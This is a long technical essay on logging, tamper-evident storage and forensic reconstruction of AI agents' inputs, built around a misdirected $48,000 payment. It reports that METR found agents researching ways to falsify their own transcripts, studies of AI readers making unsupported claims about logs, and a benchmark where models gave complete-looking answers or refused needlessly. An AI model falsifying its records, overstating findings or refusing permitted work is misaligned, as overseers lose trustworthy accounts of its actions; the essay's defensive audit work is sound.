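*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Customers of the leading providers can follow this advice only in part. OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form by default. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back on later requests, and at most a readable summary.

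The harness should save the encrypted copy of the reasoning unchanged and label any summary as a summary. The record can do without the readable reasoning, because it is the agent's own account and not a required field. But once the harness sends the encrypted copy back to the model, that copy becomes part of the model's next input, so the company can store the input exactly and still be unable to read all of it.

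The company should decide beforehand whether an intact but unreadable item counts as recovered. It could reasonably count reasoning, but it should count a compaction item only if it also has the original messages, because the item may have replaced the invoice or the vendor record.

### Memory and rewritten history

A log that only adds messages stops matching the model's input as soon as the harness removes one. Suppose the agent's note with the wrong account number enters the input at step 3, and the harness deletes it at step 9 to save space. The log still contains the note, so an investigator might conclude that the note was in the model's input when the model requested the payment at step 14.

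The recorder in *Delivered, Not Used* handles this by logging removals and rewrites as separate events. To rebuild the request at step 14, an investigator can start from the first message and apply each addition, removal and rewrite in order up to that step. The rebuilt request would not contain the note, but the agent might still have acted on the note earlier, for instance by copying the account number into a message that remained.

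The recorder links a remembered note to its request by relying on the memory software to report where it placed the note, along with a hash of the text. It checks this report against the request it captured to determine whether the model received the whole note or only the beginning. If a length limit had cut off the words "account closed in May", someone reading the full note in the memory store would be misled about what the model received.

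The researchers used the system on 8,000 recorded runs of programming agents to find out whether memory was useful, not to settle disputes. When the memory is built into someone else's product, the recorder may have only occasional copies of the memory store, and would miss a note that changed twice between copies. The recorder also captures requests on their way to the provider, so it can't show what a provider's server removes afterwards.

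Compaction can create memories. Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can warn a model to save important content to memory before a summary replaces the conversation. A detail from the invoice could therefore leave the conversation and return later as a note. The company needs a record of both events to trace the detail back to the invoice.

### Retries

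A payment needs one identifier that stays the same across retries, and each attempt needs its own log entry, so that an investigator can tell a retry from a second intended payment.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, the client uses the same identifier when it retries a request. If the service has already recorded a decision under that identifier, it returns the stored answer instead of making a new entry. Beshane's recorder does the same, but it also rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content, which would catch a "retry" in which the account number had changed.

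These protections cover only the company's log. If the bank ignores the identifier, it may still pay twice.

Timeouts can also create two records of one action. In the tests with a crashed cache, the decision service sometimes answered so slowly that the client stopped waiting, ran the call and saved a gap marker. The service later recorded a decision for the same call. This happened to 65 calls. Both records were accurate, but anyone who counted approved and unapproved calls separately would have counted those calls twice. A shared identifier lets an investigator combine the two records.

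### Work passed between agents

When one agent hands a task to another, the evidence is split between them. Suppose one agent reads the forged invoice and tells a second agent to "pay this supplier $48,000", with the account number. The second agent makes the payment. Even its complete context could contain only that instruction, because the invoice and the email that carried it were in the first agent's input.

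The company therefore also has to capture the first agent's context, even though that agent has no payment tool. The handoff record should include the exact message, the identifiers of both tasks, and the permissions that passed between the agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call, not just the final credential, which may not show how the agent got its authority.

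*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives responsibility for keeping agents' records consistent to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. This is straightforward when one company runs all the agents. If the first agent belongs to a customer or a contractor, the paying company can save the message it received but not the invoice the message was based on. It therefore needs an agreement that the other party will keep its own record under the same identifier.

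## Storing the record so that it can be trusted later

A saved context may sit in storage for months before anyone needs it. Meanwhile, an attacker could alter it, an administrator could accidentally delete part of it, or the company could change it to win a dispute. Storage therefore has to make these changes detectable. It also has to let the company delete personal data it has no right to keep, and these two aims conflict.

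### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash chain links records so that changing one also changes the hashes computed for those that follow. Each record contains the previous record's hash, and software computes the record's own hash from that hash and the record's content. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters; real ones usually have 64.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
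|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, manager approves $48,000 to the account ending 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, agent pays $48,000 to the account ending 9920 | 7c1e | b52a |
| 3 | 14:03, bank confirms the payment | b52a | e908 |

Suppose someone changes the account in record 2 to 4471, so that the payment appears to match the approval. An auditor who recomputes the hash of record 2 gets 41d7 instead of b52a. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with 41d7, it no longer matches the copy in record 3, which is still b52a.

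A more careful forger would also put 41d7 into record 3 and recompute that record's hash, which might become 2f6b. All three records would then be consistent again. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a chain alone exposes only a forger who cannot rewrite every record after the altered one.

Digital signatures make rewriting the record harder. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can recompute the hashes but cannot produce valid signatures. The company should keep the private key outside the harness, because otherwise an attacker who controls the harness could sign forged records.

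The company still has the key, so the supplier has only the company's word that nobody rewrote and re-signed the log. To address this, an independent party, called a witness, notes at 14:05 that the log has three records and that the last hash is e908. The company can then no longer present the altered chain, which ends in 2f6b, or a chain of two records. The witness doesn't need to see the records.

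A witness protects only the records that were in the log at its last reading. If it reads the log once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite new records. More frequent readings cost more and reveal more about when the company's agents are active.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- Level 0, none: anyone who can write to the log can change an entry without detection.
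- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes tie them together.
- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: an outsider can verify entries, or batches of them, without relying on the system that produced them.

Aegis, the gateway they tested, reaches level 3. Of the other approaches they surveyed, very few protect their records against tampering at all.

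The levels describe techniques but not who controls them, and that control matters in a dispute. A company that signs a level 3 log with its own key can rewrite the log if nobody else has a copy of it, but it could not secretly rewrite a level 2 log if an independent witness holds the latest hash.

Protection also has to start early. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature cannot certify that a record was unmodified before it was signed. If the company signs its March log in June, after the supplier complains, the signature shows only that the log has not changed since June.

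### What an intact record can prove

None of these methods shows that a record was true when the recorder wrote it. If someone had tampered with the vendor database, the harness would have recorded the false account number accurately, and the chain would have preserved it. A compromised recorder could also write a cleaned-up version of events, with valid hashes and signatures.

They also don't show that the recorder captured every action. If the agent pays a supplier through a route that bypasses the gateway, the log has no entry for the payment, but its chain is still unbroken. To find the omission, the company needs a list of payments from another source, such as its bank statement.

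*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* offers a way to state these limits precisely. It treats each use of evidence as a claim with six parts, and its main example is an approval. Adapted to the manager's approval of the $48,000, the claim would look like this:

| Part of the claim | For the manager's approval |
|---|---|
| Event | The approval at 14:00 |
| Property | Someone recorded an approval under the manager's identity |
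| Mechanism | A signed entry, its place in the sequence and an outside copy of its hash |
| Assumptions | Only the manager could use her key, the recorder was working, and her role and the policy version are still on file |
| Limitation | It does not show that she had the authority to approve the payment or understood it |
| Threat | Someone later denies or alters the approval |

An investigator can use the assumptions to decide what to check next. If the manager had lent her password to a colleague, the entry would be intact and the signature valid, but the claim would fail. An outside copy of the hash supports a different claim, that the entry existed by the time the copy was made. It does not establish exactly when the approval happened, so it cannot by itself show that the approval came before the payment.

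The paper also recommends separating the people and software that produce evidence from the agents they observe. This matters because METR found that agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. A small company could approximate the separation by using different keys or an outside audit service. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test a system.

### Two working designs

The draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree. Software builds the tree by hashing the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Whoever keeps the log can then prove that it contains a particular entry by handing over a few hashes, about 20 for a log of a million entries. A supplier could check the record of its own payment without seeing anyone else's.

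Version 1.0 computes an entry's hash from nine fields, including the time, the action and the outcome, but omits the approver's identity, the policy version and the separate field for a hash of the action's arguments. Someone could change the approver's name on the $48,000 payment, and the chain would still pass every check. Microsoft warns against relying on the omitted fields to detect tampering and plans to include them in the hash in version 1.1. Until then, a company could copy them into the entry's general data field, which the hash covers.

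The design is also built for speed rather than completeness. Recording must not delay the agent's decisions, and when the export queue is full, the software discards the oldest events. If a write to storage fails, the software that requested it gets no error, so a gateway that relied on this interface alone could not hold back a payment until its record was safe. The current preview version does not send hashes to an outside party. It keeps entries for 90 days by default, so the record of the $48,000 payment could be gone before the supplier complained.

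Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, is designed to let a vendor's customers check the vendor's log. The project's own description, *halo-record*, says that its hash chain starts from a row of 64 zeros and that anyone can recompute every hash without a key. It also says that if only the vendor holds the log, the vendor could delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain. The package therefore lets an outside witness store the number of records and the latest hash, though this would prove little to a customer if the vendor ran the witness.

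Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of an action's arguments, not the raw arguments. Reconstructing the context would therefore require a separate copy of the full text, as it would with the format in Sharif's draft. Most adopters in August were engineers and security researchers trying it out, according to *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026).

Neither format is a standard. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, lists several competing drafts for signed or chained records of agents' actions.

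### Keeping the evidence and deleting the data

The context of the $48,000 payment might include a supplier's phone number, which is personal data that the company may have to delete when it no longer needs it. It might also include a password that a tool returned by mistake, which a thief could use, and a lawyer's advice about a dispute with the supplier. The advice is probably privileged, meaning the company can refuse to disclose it in court, so an investigator should not give the supplier the whole context without checking it first.

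If nobody can change a log, the usual way to allow deletion is to store the text outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain. The links between the records still match after the company deletes the text. Microsoft's specification similarly requires software that purges old entries to keep their hashes.

A hash may reveal a short or predictable text. A computer can hash every possible nine-digit account number within minutes and see which one matches. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

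There are four common ways to limit the exposure of the text itself.

| Method | What an investigator can recover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Everything except the removed text, which is gone for good | The software removes the account number in dispute, or misses a password |
| Encryption with a key the company can destroy | The exact text until someone destroys the key, then only the hash | Someone loses the key, or one key covers several people's data |
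| A pointer to the text | The exact text, as long as its source keeps that version | The source changes or deletes it |
| Restricted access | The exact text | A full copy remains for a thief to steal, and any duty to delete it still applies |

Redaction suits passwords and access keys, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the secret itself. Halo-record's redaction matches common patterns of secrets and personal data, as Zorz explains, so a secret in an unusual format could get through. Redaction is riskier for facts that could decide a dispute. If software must hide account numbers, it can replace each one with a consistent label such as "account A". An investigator could then see that the note and the vendor record disagreed, though not which account belonged to the supplier.

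Encrypting the record with a key that can be destroyed preserves the most evidence while still allowing deletion. Destroying the key makes the record and every encrypted backup unreadable, so staff do not have to find and edit each copy. Readable copies, such as an extract that an investigator saved to her laptop, are not affected.

The company has to choose what each encryption key covers. If each payment has its own key, deleting one person's data destroys the payment's whole context, including the parts that concern other people. Giving each person a key avoids this, but the recorder must then identify whose data each passage contains, which is difficult in an ordinary email. Someone could also destroy a key to hide a payment, so destroying a key should require two people and leave its own record.

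If the record stores pointers, a deletion at the source takes effect everywhere, but the evidence depends on another department's deletion schedule. If the mail system deletes messages after 60 days, the supplier's email will be gone when the complaint arrives, although its hash could still be used to verify a copy the supplier kept.

Restricting access leaves the evidence complete. The company can require two people to open a context and can record each opening. This limits casual reading by staff but offers less protection against a thief who takes over an administrator's account.

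For payments, a company could sensibly remove passwords, encrypt the rest of the record under a separate key for each payment, and let only investigators request the keys. It would destroy each key on a fixed date, late enough to cover both the legal minimum and the period in which disputes usually arise. It also needs a way to suspend the destruction, because a complaint may arrive a week before the key is due to be destroyed.

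### ProofWeave keeps the proof and leaves out the text

*Towards ProofWeave* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that stores as little text as possible. At the time of an action, it creates a single signed record of what the agent intended or attempted, how the control that checked the action responded, and which policy was in force. The record contains identifiers, hashes, check results and encrypted references to protected material. By default, the log leaves out full prompts, credentials and complete model replies.

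Linking each action to its check when the action is recorded saves an investigator from matching them later. If a task produces 101 records of actions and 101 of checks, with no shared identifiers, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. With ProofWeave there is only one, because the record already names both the action and the check. When evidence is missing or incomplete, a query returns "indeterminate" instead of a pass or a failure.

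Lupo and colleagues estimate, using assumed rather than measured record sizes, that the design reduces the evidence for one software project from 0.79 to 0.15 megabytes. The smaller figure counts only the reduced records and the links between them, so a company that also kept the full prompts would need more space.

For the $48,000 payment, ProofWeave could show that the payment software checked the request under version 3 of the policy. To read the remembered note, an investigator would have to follow an encrypted reference to a copy that the company had chosen to keep. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that the log can't prove that submitted statements are true or that the system reported every event.

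### How long model providers keep the text

A company that loses its own copy of the model's input is unlikely to get it back from the provider after the first few weeks, based on published terms, most of them as they stood in November 2026.

| Service | How long it normally keeps prompts and replies | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting misuse | With OpenAI's approval |
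| Anthropic API, most models | No more than 30 days | By arrangement |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Only with Anthropic's authorisation |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | With approval for each project |
| Google Cloud's agent platform | Up to 90 days, for some customers | If the customer takes specific steps |

These are default periods with exceptions. OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it or to protect people from harm. For Anthropic's other models, *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while the more recent *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Google applies the 55 days to prompts, accompanying context and replies. Google Cloud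 exempts customers with a master agreement from its 90-day logging.

Providers keep these logs to detect misuse, so a customer may not be able to get its own text back from them. The name "audit log" can also mislead. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that audit logs cover administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, and do not contain prompts or replies.

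Some services that store an agent's whole session keep it longer. Anthropic retains transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, and does not offer zero retention for that service. An investigator could still find a March transcript there in June, but an account administrator could have deleted it.

Zero retention limits only what the provider keeps. A customer that chooses it can still save every input itself, and that copy is then the only one. With OpenAI's version, the server also ignores requests to store a response, so a saved response identifier would not retrieve the response even the next day.

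Zero retention has become harder to obtain for the most capable models. Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum with Fable 5 because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models while it introduces a replacement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that replacement, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a similar system in August. OpenAI's current terms require customers who use that system to set up storage they control.

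Such storage could give a company a second copy of the model's inputs. But both systems exist to detect misuse, and Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic. The company would have to check what the copy contains and how long it is kept, then link each input to the right payment.

### Does keeping the full context cost too much?

Saving the context of 10,000 protected actions a year takes little space, but a manager at a large company with that many a day might object to the expense. At about 4 bytes a token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes 0.4 megabytes, so the company would store:

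- 0.4 MB × 10,000 = 4 GB a day
- 4 GB × 365 = 1,460 GB, or about 1.5 TB a year before compression

That would fit on one ordinary disk. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, storing a full year's contexts would cost about $37 a month. If the company kept contexts for seven years, the bill would level off at around $260 a month. Backups would multiply these figures by two or three.

Processing a context with a model costs far more than storing it. If a provider charges $3 per million input tokens, the model takes 30 cents to read a 100,000-token context once. Storing that context for seven years at the assumed storage price costs less than a tenth of a cent.

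The estimate counts one input per action, but an agent that takes 20 steps before a payment sends the model 20 inputs. Saving each in full would require up to 29 TB a year. Most of that text is repeated, because the harness resends the earlier conversation at every step. Software can store each passage once and record which inputs contained it, which brings the total back towards 1.5 TB.

Images can push storage well above the estimate. A scanned invoice may take up a megabyte or more although the model processes it as a few thousand tokens, and an agent that operates a web browser may send a screenshot at every step. With 20 one-megabyte screenshots per action, a year's images would take up 73 TB and cost about $1,800 a month to store at the same price. The company could reduce the volume by compressing the images or keeping only those from the steps that led to the payment.

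The price of storing text is therefore a poor reason to discard the context of protected actions. Staff time is a better reason, because someone has to manage the keys, review requests for access, and find one person's data among 3.65 million contexts a year when she asks the company to delete it. This work grows with the amount of sensitive text, so the company can reduce it by protecting fewer actions or keeping unnecessary personal data out of the agent's input.

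## Rebuilding the context from records, including incomplete ones

In June, the supplier complains about an invoice that the company's books have listed as paid since March. An investigator has to recover the twelve fields for that payment from the harness, the gateway, the bank and several other systems, and say which fields she could not recover.

### Whose records the investigator can open

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by the evidence available to the investigator. White-box access provides the model itself and its training data. Grey-box access provides the logs, instructions, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. Black-box access provides only inputs and outputs.

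In the invoice dispute, the model provider has white-box access, the paying company has grey-box access, and the supplier has black-box access. The company can find out what the model received, but only the provider could check whether bad training data made the error more likely. The supplier can see little more than a missing payment.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, so the investigator should suspend all scheduled deletions before she starts reading. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing copies of its disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so the relevant logs may already be gone when the investigation begins. Its conversation transcripts last longer, and deleting a conversation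 only renames the file.

### From the bank's record to the model's input

For the $48,000 payment, the work would go as follows.

1. **Start from the bank.** The bank's record shows $48,000 leaving at 13:59:56 on 12 March for an account ending 9920. It also holds the identifier that the harness attached to the request. The bank has this record whether or not the agent logged the payment.
2. **Find the agent's record.** The investigator searches the harness and gateway logs for the same identifier and finds one request and one confirmation. Without an identifier, she would have to match the amount, account and time, and could confuse two similar payments.
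3. **Put the events in order.** By the clocks alone, the bank paid before the manager gave her approval at 14:00:20. But the gateway sent the request at 14:02:50 and received the bank's confirmation at 14:03:02. The bank must have acted between those moments, so its clock is between 2 minutes 54 seconds and 3 minutes 6 seconds behind the gateway's. The gateway also numbers its entries, and the manager's approval is entry 611 while the release of the payment is entry 614. The approval came first.
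4. **Link the payment call to its input.** The harness stored the model's reply, which contains the call, together with the request that produced it. The investigator needs that request, and not simply the nearest one in time, because the harness may have been running several tasks at once.
5. **Rebuild the input.** In this case the harness saved most parts of the input as text but saved the remembered note only as a pointer. The investigator puts the parts back in their recorded order, after applying any removals or compaction up to that request.
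6. **Check the hashes.** The harness stored a hash of each part and one of the whole input. Every part except the note matches its hash. She cannot check the hash of the whole input without the note.
7. **List every gap.** For each field, she writes down whether she recovered and verified it, recovered it without being able to verify it, or could not find it. If a record shows that something did not happen, such as a refund, she cites that record.

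The links in step 4 are easy to get wrong when the software does not store them. In OpenClaw, each tool result carries the identifier of its call, but the log entries listing the tools available to the model do not name a conversation, so Gruber and Hilgert had to match them to conversations by time. When one OpenClaw agent hands a task to another, the instruction appears in the second agent's transcript as a user's message, so an investigator could blame a person for something an agent wrote. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the logs with the transcript, since a call that appears only in the logs may mean that someone altered the transcript.

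Other software infers the missing links. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that uses a chronological log to infer which steps depended on which. According to its conclusion, no benchmark with known correct answers exists for judging these inferences. An investigator should therefore treat an inferred link as a lead to check.

The investigator's results look like this.

| Fields | Result |
|---|---|
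| Payment as executed | Recovered from the bank: $48,000 to the account ending 9920 |
| Approval | Recovered: a manager approved $48,000 to the account ending 4471 |
| Rules in force | Recovered: the gateway checked that an approval existed, but not which account it covered |
| User input and vendor record | Recovered, hashes match: both give the account ending 4471 |
| Instructions and tool definitions, policy, tool calls | Recovered, hashes match: 9920 appears only in the payment call and the bank's reply |
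| Model and settings, authority | Recovered |
| Memory | Missing: the pointer leads to a later version of the note |
| Resulting state | Recovered: the ledger shows the invoice as paid, and the bank statement shows no money coming back |

### The overwritten note

The agent rewrote the note on 2 April, and the new text does not match the stored hash. The investigator has to look for an older copy.

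OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, and when the agent reads, writes or edits one, the transcript records the operation and its content. Gruber and Hilgert point out that an investigator can use these entries to recover earlier versions of a file. The method misses any change a person made directly to the file, so a recovered version may look complete and still be wrong. If the harness stored a hash of the file, the investigator can check the recovered version against it. OpenClaw does not store the input it assembles for the model, so in practice an investigator can only approximate what the model received.

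The paying company has a backup of the memory store from 28 February, but the note in it does not match the hash either. During a later task, the agent must have written the version it used in March. The company discarded the transcript of that later task because the task included no protected action. Rerunning the agent would not help, since a faithful rerun needs the missing note.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving agents, recommends recording memory in full if the agent can write to it. If the company had done this, it would have had the note. Memory is a required field on the company's own list, so this reconstruction counts as a failure, although the investigator can still establish a lot.

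### A finding that the records support

She could defend this statement:

> On 12 March the bank moved $48,000 to an account ending 9920, at the request of the company's payment agent. A manager had approved a $48,000 payment, but to an account ending 4471. The model's input included a note from the agent's memory, which the agent overwrote on 2 April. A search of the surviving transcripts and backups found no matching copy. Every other part of the input matches its stored hash, and none contains the number 9920. The records do not establish where that number came from.

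The number may well have come from the note, since she found it nowhere else in the input. But the model could also have produced a wrong number by itself, and the note could have been about delivery dates. If she used a plain text search, it would have missed a number written with spaces or contained in a scanned image, so she needs to look at the invoice herself.

The finding is useful despite the gap. It rules out the invoice and the vendor record, and it shows that the gateway wrongly accepted an approval for a different account. The company can fix that fault without knowing what was in the note.

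*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily AI readers go beyond what the records support. The researchers studied 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. They had asked each agent to cite the inputs behind its action with short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table matched each label to its record. Two language models then read the logs and reported which cited records contained a particular value, such as an account number.

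The researchers withheld the table in 28 cases that nobody could answer without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsupported claims in 26 of them, and 22 of those claims happened to be correct. Checking only for correct answers would have counted those 22 guesses as sound findings. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of them correct. In 11 cases the two models made the same correct guess, so agreement between readers does not prove that the evidence supports their answer.

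With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that searched for the exact text and looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table, because it reported insufficient evidence when a link was missing. For this kind of matching, an investigator should rely on such a program and use a language model only to suggest where to look. The study simulated one bank and included no human investigators, so it does not show how often people make the same mistake.

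### What someone could see at a given moment

A dispute can also depend on what a person or an agent could have known. The company might ask whether the manager who approved the invoice could have seen a warning about the supplier. To answer, an investigator has to rebuild what several systems held at the time of the approval, then remove whatever the manager wasn't allowed to open.

*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes a system that does this for testing agents. In its invented example, a payments service fails at 18:42 and engineers resolve the incident at 20:55. At 19:05, an engineer called Rohan asks an agent for the incident's status.

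| Field of the incident record | At 19:05 | In the final record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Acknowledged | Resolved |
| Timeline | 3 entries | 10 entries |
| Root cause | None yet | Full text |
| Time resolved | Blank | 20:55 |

Someone checking the agent's answer against the final record would mark "acknowledged" as wrong. Leaving out records created after 19:05 would not prevent this, because the incident record already existed and people added the later facts to it.

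The system works backwards from the final record in two stages. Fixed rules remove entries dated after the chosen time, blank any value with a later timestamp, and blank values that depend on those, such as the duration of an incident that is still open. A language model then fills in what the timestamps cannot settle. It infers the status, for example, and rewords descriptions that mention later events. The system does this in advance for every moment at which something happened, and stores only the differences from the final record. What person P could see at time t is then:

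Σ(t, P) = { a* ⊕ δ(a, t) : τ(a) ≤ t and P ∈ acc(a) }

Here a* is the final state of record a, δ(a, t) is the stored difference for time t, and ⊕ means applying that difference. The time a record was created is τ(a), and the set of people allowed to see it is acc(a). The conditions keep only records that existed by time t and that P is allowed to see. At 19:05, Rohan's view includes the incident with three timeline entries. Priya, a product manager who learns of the incident only by email, would see nothing about it at that time because the first email reaches her at 21:00.

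For real records, the differences have to come from saved earlier versions. If the personnel department overwrote the leave limit with a new one and kept no history, no rule about timestamps could recover the old limit.

An investigator would need to change two parts of the design. A status or description inferred by a language model is acceptable in a test with invented data, but it isn't evidence of what a real record contained, so she should leave such values blank or label them as inferred. Sahu and Arora say that checking whether a reconstruction matches the actual past remains an open problem. The formula also gives each record one fixed list of permitted people, but real permissions change, so she needs the access rights as they stood at time t. Even a correct view shows only which records someone could have opened, not which ones they read.

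### Limits on what the agent may have done

Sometimes the records for an entire period are missing. Suppose the gateway's log for the hour after the payment is gone, and the agent had permission to open 12,000 customer files. The investigator cannot list what the agent did in that hour, but she may be able to rule out some actions.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* turns this idea into a definition. Let E′ be the records that survive, and let Rec(E′) be everything the agent may have done, given those records. The records are reconstructible if two conditions hold:

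1. What the agent actually did always falls within Rec(E′).
2. If E″ contains all of E′ and possibly more, then Rec(E″) ⊆ Rec(E′), so extra evidence can narrow the possibilities but never widen them.

If the company knows only the agent's permissions, it must assume that the agent may have opened any of the 12,000 files. The company can narrow this to 35 files if the file server's own log shows that the agent entered only the folder containing them.

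A bound is tight enough to settle a question only if every possibility within it gives the same answer. The bound of 12,000 files rules out no customers, so the company would have to warn all of them or none. The bound of 35 rules out 11,965 customers, and the company can warn the other 35 without knowing which files the agent opened. The bound on the overwritten note doesn't help, because the surviving records are consistent with both a note that contained the number 9920 and one that did not.

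A bound can also be too tight. If the agent could reach copies of the files on a second server, the figure of 35 is wrong, and it would mislead readers more than the loose bound because it looks precise. Each bound therefore needs a stated reason to believe its source is complete.

A bound can meet the definition without being useful. An investigator who always answered "anything the agent had permission to do" would satisfy both conditions, provided the permissions held, but would learn nothing from new evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes measuring how tight the bounds are but gives no results.

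Its test of the definition is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that both conditions held in all 1,000 simulated tasks. But for the second condition, it says the reconstruction never shrank as records were added, whereas the definition requires it never to grow. A bound that never shrank or grew would stay the same however much evidence arrived. The test may have tracked the list of confirmed actions, which does get longer, or the wording may be a mistake. Either way, the result does not show that more evidence tightens the bound.

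The paper is more convincing when it insists that a missing record must never look the same as an absence of action. If the company treated the lost hour as one without activity, it would conclude that the agent had opened no files during that time. To prevent this, each record should identify the records before, after and alongside it, so that an investigator can tell that one is missing even if she cannot read it.

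The paper also tested how often a hash chain reveals a missing record. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random, the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, all except those at the end of the log. Regularly confirming the latest hash, which a witness can do, revealed the rest.

### A benchmark for a different problem

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether an AI system reports that it was allowed to see only part of the relevant material. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, by the same author, incorrectly cites it as measuring how well a system's evidence supports reconstruction when some of that evidence is unavailable.

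Each of its 72 tasks has six invented documents and a user with limited access rights. In one, the system must advise whether a company purchase should go ahead. The documents it may read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted one reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the purchase. One of the readable documents refers to restricted material, which gives the system a reason to qualify its advice.

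The main score is the share of incomplete tasks in which the system gives an answer that looks complete, without correctly reporting what is missing. A program that simply answered from the permitted documents did this every time. Among the language models, Claude Haiku did it in 6 of the 21 incomplete tasks about company purchases (28.6%), and GPT-4o did it in one. The other three never did. In tasks about security incidents, Haiku made the opposite mistake and refused 21.4% of the time when it could safely have given a partial answer. Tallam describes these results as preliminary, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

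None of the tasks involves an agent's log or a bound on what an agent did, so a good score would not show that a company's records can be reconstructed. The benchmark is still relevant because investigators increasingly use AI to read long records, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. The paying company could run a similar test by giving an assistant the payment records without the note and checking whether its summary mentions the gap.

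### When only the text survives

In the worst case, the logs are gone and only the text the agents wrote is left, perhaps pasted into an email. Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, point to a technique called implicit execution tracing, which can partly recover which agent wrote what. They do not regard it as a substitute for good logging.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which agent wrote each passage of a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens its model chooses. Readers do not notice the change, but someone who holds all the keys can score how well each token fits each agent's key. Software averages these scores over a sliding window of text, credits the passage to the agent with the highest average, and marks a boundary where the leading agent changes.

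In tests with teams of four to six agents, the technique attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that used only the wording attributed less than 33% correctly.

Another test produced much lower figures, but it used a different task and different data, so they do not show a decline from those results. Software had to read transcripts of failed tasks and name the agent responsible for each failure. Three methods named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names. When all names were removed, the methods succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases if the text carried the hidden signals, and in at most 4.2% if it did not.

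The technique works only if the company builds it in before the agents write anything and can control how the model chooses its tokens, which a provider may not allow. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate forgery or removal. For the $48,000 payment, the technique might show which of two agents wrote the instruction to pay, if the instruction was long enough to score, but it could not recover the invoice, the approval or the note.

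## Rerunning the agent, and what a recovered context explains

An investigator with a complete context can run the agent again on the same material and see whether it still sends the $48,000 to the wrong account. The company in the invoice case can't do this faithfully, because it lost the note from the agent's memory. Suppose a backup had held the March version of the note, and that version gave the account ending 9920.

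### Three things to run again

The investigator could repeat only the automatic rule check, rerun the agent on the recorded tool results (frozen replay), or rerun it with tools that query the current state of the world (live rerun).

The rule check is the easiest part to repeat because it doesn't involve a model. In an example from *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), an agent asks to send an email. The control software puts the request into a standard form, so requests that differ only in field order or a stray space become identical. It then checks the request against version 12 of the policy and the current state of the system, and holds it for a person's approval. Repeating the check with the same request, policy and state gives the same decision. With a stricter policy or a changed state, the software refuses the email.

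For the invoice, the investigator could rerun the gateway's rule on the recorded payment request and the manager's approval. The rule would allow the payment again because it doesn't compare account numbers. If she added that comparison and the gateway then refused, she would know that the new rule would have stopped the payment. She needs the original inputs for this. Fatmi's sample record holds only a hash of the system's state, so the company would have to store the state itself somewhere else. Rerunning the rule can't show why the agent chose account 9920.

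In a frozen replay, the harness gives the model the recorded input and answers its tool calls with the recorded results. The agent may make a call it did not make the first time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that recorded responses are then not enough, and that the experimenter needs a rule for unmatched calls. For an investigation, the safest rule is to stop the run and note where it departed from the original, because an invented response would give the model evidence the original agent never had. The investigator can avoid much of the problem by replaying only the last request before the payment, since its saved input already contains the earlier tool results, but this would not test how the agent got to that point.

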